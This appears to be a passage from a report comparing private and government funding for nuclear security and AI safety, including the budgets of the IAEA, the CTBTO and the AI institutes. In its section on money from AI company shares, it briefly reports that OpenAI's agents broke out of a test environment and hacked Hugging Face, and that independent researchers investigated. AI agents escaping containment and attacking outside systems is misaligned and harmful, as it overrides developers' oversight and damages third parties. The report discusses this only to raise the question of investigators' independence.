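The foundation's 2024 evaluation, based on interviews with 68 people, found that nearly half of the ten organizations in the largest part of the capstone had secured some replacement funding. Most still worried about continuing their work at the same level. A few grantees reported that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of the capstone on bringing new people into the field, so its exit undid some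 of what the capstone was meant to achieve.

The damage to jobs and planning is better documented, and some established groups coped well. Tierney had written to supporters in 2021 "with considerable urgency", but told Inside Philanthropy in 2024 that the center was "very stable". It was still publishing analyses of the nuclear budget in 2026. Toma had argued that a shake-up could have some benefit, because donors sometimes keep weak organizations alive for years without giving them enough money to succeed, and some groups might do better to merge or close.

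### Donors after the invasion of Ukraine

The war put nuclear danger back in the news, but MacArthur did not return to the field and no donor of similar size took its place. Fuhrmann and Toma cited a 2022 poll in which 75 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that Russia would target the United States with nuclear weapons. Two years after the invasion, Inside Philanthropy found that nuclear security was struggling the most of the four fields MacArthur was leaving. Funding had fallen while both danger and public attention rose, which is hard to explain if donors simply follow either one.

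The largest new effort, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, came more than three years after the invasion. Its members include Carnegie, Longview, PAX sapiens, Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation, and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. It announced $10.2 million over two years, or about $5 million a year, which is less than a third of what MacArthur had been giving. Some of that money is not new, because Carnegie was already a major donor.

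Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the first round drew nearly 500 applications, and that the consortium awarded $5.4 million from more than $68 million in promising proposals. Since the awards covered only about 8% of that total, the field seems to be short of money rather than ideas, although applicants may ask for more than they need and the donors decided which proposals were promising. The consortium opened a second call in April 2026.

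Carnegie Corporation of New York's own giving has changed little in nominal terms. It expected to make about $8 million in nuclear grants in 2020, and in January 2026 it announced $8.2 million for 20 organizations, including eight grants through the consortium. If that was its full nuclear budget for the year, its giving had fallen by about a fifth since 2020 after inflation. Among the smaller donors, Ploughshares made more than 40 grants worth nearly $3 million over several months of 2020. The Skoll Foundation, which Bender had listed as leaving or cutting back, said in 2024 that it had no plans to change its nuclear work.

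The remaining donors are also changing what they fund. Longview lists the effects of AI-enabled targeting, space systems and missile defense as its first priority, ahead of arms control after the expiry of New START. Carnegie's latest grants include research on how AI and space affect nuclear risks. Such technologies can add to the danger, for instance by giving leaders less time to decide whether an attack is real.

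## The growth of private AI safety funding

Private funding for AI safety grew while nuclear groups were looking for donors to replace MacArthur. Donors committed roughly $500 million to $600 million to AI safety in 2025, more than ten times Toma's estimate of yearly private giving on nuclear issues. In 2026 they will probably commit between $1.3 billion and $1.9 billion. Most of the money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give mainly through Coefficient Giving. Other donors, with fortunes made from AI company shares, could soon become just as important.

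### The early field and the collapse of FTX

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists took the subject seriously. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), a shortage of researchers and uncertainty about what would help both held back its early grants. One early grant, made in 2019, gave $250,000 to students linked to a Stanford group for a side project to train software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first class had five fellows. The program, now called MATS, trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

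Totals for these years are rough. The usual figure for the whole field in 2017, about $9 million, is poorly documented and is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. According to a count quoted by Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy made $336 million in AI safety grants between 2017 and 2024, about 12 percent of its giving and an average of $42 million a year. That count may be too narrow, because Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now puts its commitments for 2024 alone at $168 million.

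In 2022 the field had a second very large donor, the FTX Future Fund, until FTX collapsed that November. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a 2024 summary of more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior people in the field, reports that funding had since become "even more dramatically concentrated" under Open Philanthropy. It also reports that donors had less money just as the number of AI safety projects worth funding had risen sharply.

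The collapse also hurt nuclear funding, but AI safety recovered because its largest donor remained and later chose to give far more. In the discussion below the 2024 summary, one reader asked why Open Philanthropy did not double the roughly $30 million a year that philanthropists gave to nuclear security, a step that would barely have affected its budget. Another replied that AI and biological risks were probably more pressing, and that small grants in a new area would take staff time away from larger ones.

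The table shows how two funders' giving changed after FTX collapsed, in millions of current dollars. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, and since 2026 has also advised Moskovitz. Its figures come from Manifund and include some grants for other causes. Coefficient Giving's figures come from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and cover technical AI safety, security and building the field.

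| Year | Coefficient Giving | SFF |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 33 |
| 2024 | 168 | 41 |
| 2025 | 351 | 35 |
| 2026 | over 1,000 (expected) | 64 |

Coefficient did not plan this increase far ahead. In March 2026 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. In August, Coefficient committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. It had cut the number of people who must approve a typical grant, and it was making much larger grants. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute he is setting up.

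### Adding up the funders

Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 lists thirteen funders. The table gives the bulletin's figures in millions of dollars, along with a lower total for 2026 that excludes the least certain plans and most of the double counting.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, Manifund | 2026, lower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 0 |
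| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | 60 |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | 55 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 24 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | 0 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 1,270 |

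For 2025, Manifund counted $324 million from Coefficient's AI fund and $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million is a better measure of its AI giving, and using it lowers the year's total to $508 million. The total also leaves out some donors, including the Future of Life Institute, which gave $7 million in 2025, and Astralis, which pools money from donors in several countries and gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months, probably some of it in 2025. A range of $500 million to $600 million allows for both problems.

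The 2026 total depends mostly on what Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers. In May, Coefficient described it as money for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together, and Manifund's profile still has a similar description. By September, Coefficient expected to commit over $1 billion to AI work alone, and it reported biosecurity grants separately, at more than $150 million so far that year.

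Other reports are hard to reconcile with this. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion across all causes in 2026. About half of that was going to global health charities recommended by GiveWell, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. If AI safety received the other half, nothing would be left for biosecurity or animal welfare. But Berger told Smith that Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much as in the previous year, when it gave over $1 billion, so the $2 billion figure is probably too low for the full year.

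Coefficient's public database is even less useful because it omits some large grants and adds others months late. By mid-October, it listed only $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds, less than Coefficient committed in August.

Many of the other 2026 figures are plans. Longview's $200 million was a target on a recruitment page that it has since removed. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its causes, including animal welfare. The lower count repeats the 2025 figures for Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences, which has not announced the winners of its 2026 calls for proposals. Astralis had raised about $60 million by August toward a goal of $100 million. Lightcone Commons, a new platform for donors to fund projects together, expects to direct about $45 million in its first round, but its donors named only about $24 million when it started.

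The lower count excludes BlueDot because Coefficient is one of its main funders, and it subtracts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's grants from Manifund's row. About 14 percent of SFF's money went to causes other than AI in 2025, so the lower count removes the same share for 2026. The GTR fund started only in September, and the OpenAI Foundation has not published a list of AI safety grants, so both count as zero. This is conservative, so the true total is probably somewhat above $1.27 billion.

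All these figures are commitments, and some cover several years. Coefficient is giving two research organizations about $138 million, with $70 million going to Redwood Research over two years and $68 million to Epoch AI over three. Together, that is about $58 million a year, or 42 percent of the sum committed. If all of Coefficient's 2026 grants were spread out this way, the lower count would come to only about $700 million in the first year. Actual payments could be higher, because large grants may last longer than typical ones and grantees are also receiving money from earlier commitments. Commitments for 2026 can safely be put at more than a billion dollars, but it is less certain that payments will reach that level.

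### How much depends on one couple

About 72 percent of Manifund's 2025 total, $409 million of $566 million, passed through Coefficient. Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna provided over $200 million of the roughly $1 billion Coefficient directed across all causes that year. If they provided the same share of its AI grants, the couple's own money made up about 58 percent of Manifund's total.

The couple's share may not fall much in 2026, although more large donors are active. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, put Coefficient's expected AI grants from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, at about $1 billion, not counting other donors. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million, nearly half, of SFF's 2026 round and offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. The couple would provide about 56 percent of Manifund's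 2026 total, or around 80 percent of the lower count. An organization with grants from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons may seem to have three independent funders when much of its money comes from the couple.

The 2024 summary argued that $1 billion in an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy. A reader objected that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy was choosing its grants badly. The reply was that any single team misses good grants, and that talented people hesitate to build careers that depend on the approval of a few decision-makers. If a second funder improved decisions about $20 billion by 10 percent, the improvement alone would be worth $2 billion. Others answered that some of a new foundation's money would go to work that Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway.

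Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna probably provide a larger share of AI safety funding than the MacArthur Foundation did of nuclear security funding, but "several times" larger is hard to defend because the 10 percent figure is a guess. MacArthur's exit left many grantees short of money, which supports the case for a second large AI safety donor even if the difference in shares is smaller.

### The OpenAI Foundation's plans and payments

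The OpenAI Foundation could become the second large donor. In 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in health research, jobs and economic impact, "AI resilience" and other programs, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the resilience program (Fortune, 2026).

AI resilience is broader than AI safety because it includes preparing for biological threats and cyberattacks, some of which would not involve AI, and studying how AI affects young people. The part closest to most AI safety funding is model safety, which the OpenAI Foundation describes as independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research on finding and preventing safety problems.

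In June, the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* announced that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. By 1 November, the foundation had not published who would receive them or how much would go to model safety. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 is based on that announcement and the foundation's wider plans.

By late September the foundation had approved grant agreements worth over $750 million across all programs and had paid out nearly $200 million. It counts approved agreements toward its $1 billion goal, so it could reach the goal while still holding most of the money. Some delay is normal for multi-year grants from a new foundation, and this one had named only three people to its resilience team.

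Most of the grants the OpenAI Foundation has described in detail are for purposes other than AI safety. In December 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 American community organizations, and it later added $9.5 million for groups using AI in their work. In April 2026 it announced $100 million for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's. It may become a major AI safety donor, but its public record does not yet show that it is one.

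### Money from AI company shares

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, the payments company, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together had about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they paid out 10 percent a year, they would give $37 billion annually. Berger compared giving on that scale to four or five Gates Foundations. The annual total, spread across all causes, would equal about 6 percent of what Americans gave to charity in 2025.

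Anthropic has since gone public. According to the Associated Press, it was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and many employees have also made pledges.

It is uncertain how much of the pledged money will go to AI safety, and when. Founders and employees usually cannot sell shares for some months after a listing, and a large holder who sells quickly may push the price down. Donors can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives them an immediate tax deduction but has no legal deadline for passing the money on to working charities. Anthropic's donors could also fulfill their pledges by giving to global health, animal welfare or any other cause instead of AI safety.

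Money from AI companies also raises questions about independence. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked Redwood and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November, so its money came mainly from a fortune made at Facebook. The Next Web argued that such scrutiny will increasingly depend on the share prices of the companies being investigated.

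Some people in the field worry more about the donors' opinions. They expect Anthropic's shareholders to fund technical research the company would welcome and to avoid groups that campaign for a halt to AI development. This is a guess, since most of these shareholders have not yet donated, but donors tend to support approaches they already believe in.

Funders have tried different safeguards against conflicts of interest. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI and biosecurity companies. To avoid profiting from the policies they fund, it and Good Ventures by default donate the resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Neither rule would help a group investigating a company if its only willing donor had made a fortune there.

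### From $370 billion to money for AI safety

A model published in July 2026 estimates how much of this wealth could reach AI safety each year. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts with $310.7 billion: $221.5 billion held by the OpenAI Foundation, $78.3 billion from Anthropic's founders and $10.9 billion from its employees. Replacing the cautious employee figure with Ransohoff's $60 billion raises the total to $359.8 billion, close to the $370 billion estimate. The two therefore mostly agree about the wealth. The model then reduces it in three steps:

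yearly money for AI safety = assets × share that owners can turn into cash × share of that cash they give each year × share of giving that goes to AI safety

In the base case, Anthropic's founders give AI safety $3.68 billion a year from 2028, or 4.7 percent of their $78.3 billion in pledged shares. Many combinations of selling and giving rates would produce that result. For illustration, if the founders have sold half their pledged shares by 2028, they have $39.2 billion in cash. If they give away 20 percent of it in a year, charities receive $7.8 billion. If 47 percent of those gifts go to AI safety, the field receives about $3.7 billion.

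The estimate changes in proportion to each of its three rates. If sales and payout stayed the same but only 15 percent of gifts went to AI safety, the founders would provide $1.2 billion a year. These donors have barely begun to give, so there is little past giving on which to base any of the rates.

The OpenAI Foundation provides $3.17 billion a year in the base case, or 1.4 percent of its assets. The founders' pool is much smaller but provides more because, under the model's assumptions, a larger share of it goes to AI safety. Together the two sources provide about $6.84 billion a year, less than a fifth of Ransohoff's $37 billion for all causes. This figure excludes money from Anthropic's employees, so it is conservative in that respect.

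The projected total jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays almost level until 2035. The jump depends on the assumption that both sources can sell large amounts of stock in the same year. If either sold later or more gradually, the total would rise more slowly.

Anthropic's listing has already made part of the model outdated. The model's figures imply that the founders own about 11 percent of the company. If they still do, 80 percent of that stake was worth about $154 billion at the end of the first day's trading, roughly twice the model's pool. At the same rates, their yearly gifts to AI safety would also roughly double, and they would shrink in proportion if the share price fell.

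### Whether the field can spend it

In Chuzeville's model, AI safety organizations can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion in 2028, and about $20 billion builds up unspent by the end of 2032. Their capacity to spend catches up with the available money in 2033, as more people join the field.

The model's figure of $0.22 billion for AI safety funding in 2025 is too low, since Coefficient alone committed $0.35 billion that year. From a more realistic $0.5 billion, the $6.84 billion expected in 2028 would be an increase of about 14 times rather than 31. Donors will also probably commit more in 2026 than the model's estimate of what the field can use in 2028. These figures suggest that the shortage of capacity is less severe than the model implies, but they don't prove that the field can absorb billions, because commitments are easier to increase than useful work.

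Coefficient says the shortage is of people who can choose grants. In its May recruitment post, it expected each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and warned that with one fewer hire, that much money would usually go unspent for another year. A commenter who sometimes recommends grants for SFF doubted this, naming five organizations that could use another $10 million and pointing out that SFF's part-time recommenders directed millions of dollars after a month or two of work.

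A reply from Coefficient's side gave several reasons why good organizations might still lack money. Some want to depend less on Coefficient, some could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard, and others are waiting for staff to review them. Starting new organizations also takes far more time than judging applications, because grantmakers must first decide what kind of organization is missing and then find someone to lead it. This explains well why Coefficient needs more staff, but it mostly doesn't answer the commenter's point about established organizations, because quicker, less thorough reviews could shorten the queue for renewals.

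SFF's 2026 round gives some support to both sides. It expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million but recommended $63 million for 114 organizations, so part-time recommenders can clearly move large sums. But the head of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused "confusion and uncertainty", delayed decisions and left some recommended applications without grants. SFF later withdrew one recommendation over the recipient's public statements. BlueDot makes much smaller grants. It had made 1,276 by November 2026, averaging about $7,200 each. At that size, distributing $6.84 billion would take about 950,000 grants a year.

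## Budgets of the nuclear verification bodies and the government AI institutes

The IAEA's safeguards inspections and the CTBTO's test-ban monitoring have a combined budget of about $330 million a year, slightly less than Coefficient Giving committed to AI in August 2026 alone. Government institutes that test AI models have smaller budgets. The British institute receives £60 million a year and the American one about $11 million. Neither has a legal right to inspect the models it tests. The IAEA has legal inspection rights, but it struggled in 2025 and 2026 to collect the money its members owed.

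### The IAEA's money and inspectors

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*. Member states owe nearly all of it as compulsory dues. Including other funds, mostly voluntary contributions, the agency planned for total resources of €759 million.

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) puts member states' 2026 dues at €439.0 million. Of this, €172.4 million, or 39 percent, is for safeguards, the inspections and analysis that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The rest pays for work such as nuclear safety and helping developing countries use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. The agency collects part of its dues in dollars, and these totals count each dollar as one euro. At about $1.10 to the euro, the dues are worth roughly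 $475 million and the safeguards share about $187 million.

Each state's share starts from what it pays toward the United Nations budget. The United States pays 22 percent there and has a base rate of 25 percent at the IAEA. The 21 states on the lowest UN rate pay 0.001 percent each at both. The agency multiplies every other state's UN rate by the same number so that the shares add up to 100 percent:

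(100 − 25 − 0.021) ÷ (99.965 − 22 − 0.021) = 74.979 ÷ 77.944 ≈ 0.962

A state that pays 5 percent of the UN budget therefore has a base rate of 4.81 percent. The agency once gave 122 states a discount on their safeguards contributions, which it has been phasing out since 2006. The last group to lose it pays 88 percent of its base rate in 2026. Another 32 states, including the United States, make up the difference.

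The regular budget no longer keeps up with prices. Members approved no increase in cash terms for 2026, and the agency proposed none for 2027. The Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries, described the 2027 freeze as a further cut of 3.8 percent. If the 2026 freeze had a similar effect, the 2027 budget will buy about 7 percent less than the 2025 one. The EU (2026) reluctantly supported the frozen budget but pointed out that the amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps growing.

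Voluntary contributions provided about €246 million of the IAEA's revenue in 2025, or 34.7 percent of the €708.2 million total. They fell by 5.1 percent from the previous year, which accounted for most of the drop in total revenue. One of the main channels for these contributions is the Nuclear Security Fund, which the agency set up in 2002, after the September 2001 attacks, to help states protect nuclear material from theft. The EU complained that nuclear security work was still "overly reliant on extra-budgetary funding". Nuclear security is the IAEA work that most resembles NNSA's Global Material Security program, so a US budget cut and a fall in donations could reduce funding for the same kind of project at the same time.

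The United States is a large voluntary donor to the IAEA. A budget record on OpenOMB, *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, lists $95 million for the agency in a State Department account separate from US dues, and NNSA also provides technical support for safeguards. Voluntary money lets donors choose what the agency works on. The nuclear policy specialists John Carlson and John Tilemann warn in The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that it can give donors too much influence and weaken the agency's neutrality.

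In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Dividing the 2026 budget by these totals gives about €0.9 million per state, or €57,000 per activity. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Carlson and Tilemann count about 800 inspectors, which would mean fewer than 18 days each. Their figure probably includes analysts and other safeguards staff.

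### The CTBTO's monitoring network

The CTBTO's 2026 budget is $139.3 million, the same as in 2025, or about $145 million at market exchange rates. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 325 staff, two-thirds of whom work on verification. They run a network that monitors for shock waves underground, in the oceans and in the air, and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025 the organization had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories.

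The organization spent $158.0 million in 2025, including $23.5 million from a capital investment fund. That is about $515,000 for each of the 307 certified stations and laboratories. It spends less than that to run a station, because the total also covers data analysis, inspection training and administration, but some countries pay part of the cost of the stations they host.

Costs are likely to rise as the network ages. The CTBTO has postponed replacing major equipment by extending its life, but warns that it cannot keep doing so. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025. Member states let the organization keep $12.4 million of an old surplus that it would otherwise have returned to them, and $9.9 million of this went to maintaining the network. That money is available only once, and the EU has said it is concerned about how the frozen budget for 2026 and 2027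 will affect maintenance.

### Unpaid dues in 2025 and 2026

IAEA members should pay by the start of the year, or within 30 days of the bill if that is later. In November 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that late payments had caused what the EU (2025) called "a serious liquidity situation". By June 2026 the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a statement to the board's June meeting, added that more than half the members had not paid, including some with the largest dues.

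Carlson and Tilemann blame the United States and China, which together owe 45 percent of the budget and have increasingly paid late. Their combined share for 2026 is about $215 million. The US part, roughly $119 million, is only 5 percent of NNSA's nonproliferation account, so the expense alone doesn't explain the late payment well.

In October 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described reported US limits on funding for two agencies that the State Department had said advance national security. A month later, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid US dues. It may have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

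The CTBTO collected about 84 percent of its 2025 dues by the end of the year, down from about 95 percent in 2024. If the dues matched the budget, the shortfall was roughly $22 million. Only 104 of the 187 states that have signed the test-ban treaty had paid in full. Collection improved slightly in 2026, but the EU still asked the organization to share any contingency plans for unpaid dues.

The IAEA did not shut down in August. Its board met in September, and inspectors were still visiting Iran's Bushehr power plant. So far, the damage seems to be mainly to planning and staff. Carlson and Tilemann mention the cost of rescheduling activities and, in some cases, of not carrying them out, and the agency has looked for savings in staff benefits. Grossi's warning in June was more serious. He said that without significant payments soon, the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations,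 which include safeguards inspections.

### What the AI institutes have

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans, DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, "to maintain current operations". This is a 9 percent cut in 2026/27. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the institute's 2029/30 budget will be worth about 16 percent less than its 2025/26 budget. DSIT's total research budget will grow faster than prices over the same period, and the institute will get 0.4 percent of it. DSIT treats the figures as a guide and can move money between programs, so the institute could still get more.

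CAISI, its American counterpart within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), may grow quickly from a much lower base. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress gave it up to $10 million for FY2026. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its current funding at $11.0 million and the FY2027 request at $28.0 million. The administration requested this increase while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programs overall by 14 percent. House appropriators proposed slightly less for those programs than the administration requested, which leaves less room for CAISI to grow.

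In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supports a higher figure. As it stands, the bill would authorize less than the President has requested.

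Some of the $28.0 million would pay for work other than reducing risk. NIST wants CAISI to speed up American innovation and promote the use of American AI abroad. It also wants the center to test commercial models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and to study Chinese models.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is harder to compare. A commonly cited figure of €46.5 million is its start-up funding, not a yearly budget. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but many work on policy or promoting the use of AI. Singapore's government gave S$50 million in 2022 to the Digital Trust Centre, a university research center that became the country's AI safety institute in 2024. Spread over five years, that would be about S$10 million a year, close to CAISI's FY2026 budget.

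| Body | Yearly budget | Approximate US dollars (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, all dues, 2026 | €439.0 million | 475 |
| IAEA, safeguards only, 2026 | €172.4 million | 187 |
| CTBTO, 2026 | $139.3 million | 145 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026/27 | £60 million | 80 |
| CAISI, FY2026 | $10–11 million | 10–11 |
| CAISI, FY2027 request | $28.0 million | 28 |
| Singapore's institute, if spread over five years | S$10 million | 8 |

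The IAEA's safeguards budget is a little over twice the UK institute's and about 17 times CAISI's. The gap between NNSA's nonproliferation account and the AI institutes' budgets is much larger. International nuclear inspection is cheap, and most government money for nuclear risk reduction is spent on other work.

### Rights, independence and staff

| Body | Right of access | If someone refuses access | Who pays |
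|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Binding agreements with 191 states | Its board can report the state to the UN Security Council | 180 member states |
| CTBTO | Data from its stations; no inspections until the treaty enters into force | No penalty yet | States that signed the treaty |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements with developers | No legal penalty | UK government |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | No legal penalty | US government |
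| EU AI Office | EU AI Act | Fines | EU budget |

Safeguards agreements require states to declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Some states with little nuclear material still have an old, simplified arrangement that gives inspectors weaker rights, and the IAEA can no longer conclude whether these states are keeping their commitments.

Even a full legal right to inspect does not guarantee access. After the war of June 2025, the IAEA could not inspect the Iranian nuclear facilities that the fighting had affected, and it still could not do so a year later, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). More money would not have secured access, but the agency could turn the refusal into a formal finding. In September 2026, its 35-nation board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations,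 for the first time in 20 years, according to Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). An AI developer that refused access to the UK institute would break no law, so the institute would have no breach to report.

The CTBTO collects compulsory dues and can detect a suspected nuclear test, but it cannot yet send inspectors to the site. Its treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have either not ratified it or withdrawn their ratification. Even so, 33 of its staff prepare for inspections, and it planned a field exercise in Namibia for 2026, its first large one since 2014.

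Among the AI bodies, the EU AI Office comes closest to an inspectorate. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, test the models itself, and ask for access to source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

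The UK institute has voluntary access agreements with the major developers and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026). Companies that agree get free advice from specialists, and refusing might prompt Parliament to make testing compulsory. But a company with something to hide has the least reason to agree, and an institute that depends on companies' goodwill may hesitate to publish damaging results.

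None of these bodies is fully independent of those it checks. The IAEA's two largest contributors are nuclear-armed states that accept inspections only at sites they offer, so its money comes largely from governments with little to fear from safeguards. These governments can still pressure the agency by paying late. Taxpayers fund the UK institute's core budget, but AI companies help pay for its Alignment Project. Congress funds CAISI's core budget, but CAISI's duties include helping the industry whose products it tests.

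The nuclear bodies can find staff more easily than the AI institutes. Fewer than 5 percent of the CTBTO's posts were vacant in 2025, and few private employers compete for specialists in detecting nuclear tests. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2026, though it recruits in a much harder market. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is generous for the British civil service but far below what leading AI companies pay in salary and shares. Obernolte's bill would cap the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. He also offered, then withdrew, an amendment to lift the cap.

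### Compulsory dues and ministry budgets

IAEA members have a permanent legal obligation to fund the agency, but it cannot be sure when they will pay. The main penalty for not paying is the loss of voting rights, which applies only to members more than two years behind. A large contributor can therefore withhold a year's dues and keep its vote. The agency has proposed raising its reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. If the United States paid nothing for a year, the shortfall would be around €110 million, about three times the proposed reserve.

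A unit inside a ministry needs no contributions from anyone else once Parliament or Congress has voted its money, but a single government can shrink it or change its purpose, which no single member could do to the IAEA. CAISI, for example, was the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a more commercial mission.

A ministry can also change an institute's budget quickly. CAISI's could more than double in a year if Congress agreed to the request. IAEA members usually look for a budget that all of them will accept, which makes the agency's budget hard to cut and almost as hard to raise. The EU thinks repeated freezes are unsustainable but backed the 2027 budget for the sake of consensus. The Group of 77 wants safeguards, safety and peaceful uses of nuclear technology to count equally, so its members may resist a large increase for safeguards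 alone. Carlson and Tilemann trace the freezes to the major Western contributors, who began pressing UN bodies in the 1980s to stop growing, regardless of how important their work was.

If the AI institutes became an international inspectorate under a treaty, compulsory dues would protect it from one government's change of mind, but the IAEA's experience suggests that its budget would then grow more slowly than its workload. AI models change much faster than reactors, so a frozen budget would probably harm an AI inspectorate more than it has harmed the IAEA.

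### Is testing AI simply cheaper?

The AI institutes may have small budgets because their job is easier. They can test a model from their own offices, and only a few companies build the most advanced ones. The IAEA has to visit more than 1,300 places, and the CTBTO sent 350 shipments to 63 countries in 2025 to keep its stations working. A thorough test of one model can also be useful to every country where people use that model.

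This is a fair reason not to expect an AI institute to cost as much as the whole IAEA. But travel is probably a small part of the cost of inspection. If travel cost €1,000 for each of the 14,000 days in the field, it would total €14 million, or 8 percent of the safeguards budget. Staff account for 74 percent of the IAEA's operational regular budget. At the CTBTO, more people work in the data center than on the stations. Both bodies spend heavily on experts who interpret evidence, and AI institutes need such experts too, along with a lot of computing.

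The UK institute has about seven times CAISI's budget, although the two do similar testing. CAISI's budget understates what the US spends on this work, because CAISI can draw on other parts of the government, including the nuclear laboratories. Even so, political choice must account for much of the difference.

The institutes have small budgets partly because governments ask them to check so little. They test the models that developers give them, but do not verify that a company has no stronger model in its own data centers or that the version it sells is the one they tested. An international agreement to limit AI development would need these checks, probably with inspectors at data centers and records of where advanced chips are, which would bring the cost closer to the IAEA's.

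Some of the people closest to CAISI's budget think it is too low for the center's present duties. Obernolte wants to expand the center, so his $100 million figure partly reflects his advocacy. The administration's request is better evidence, because it would raise CAISI's funding by 155 percent in a budget that cuts most of the rest of NIST.

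## How far US nuclear laboratories have shifted toward AI

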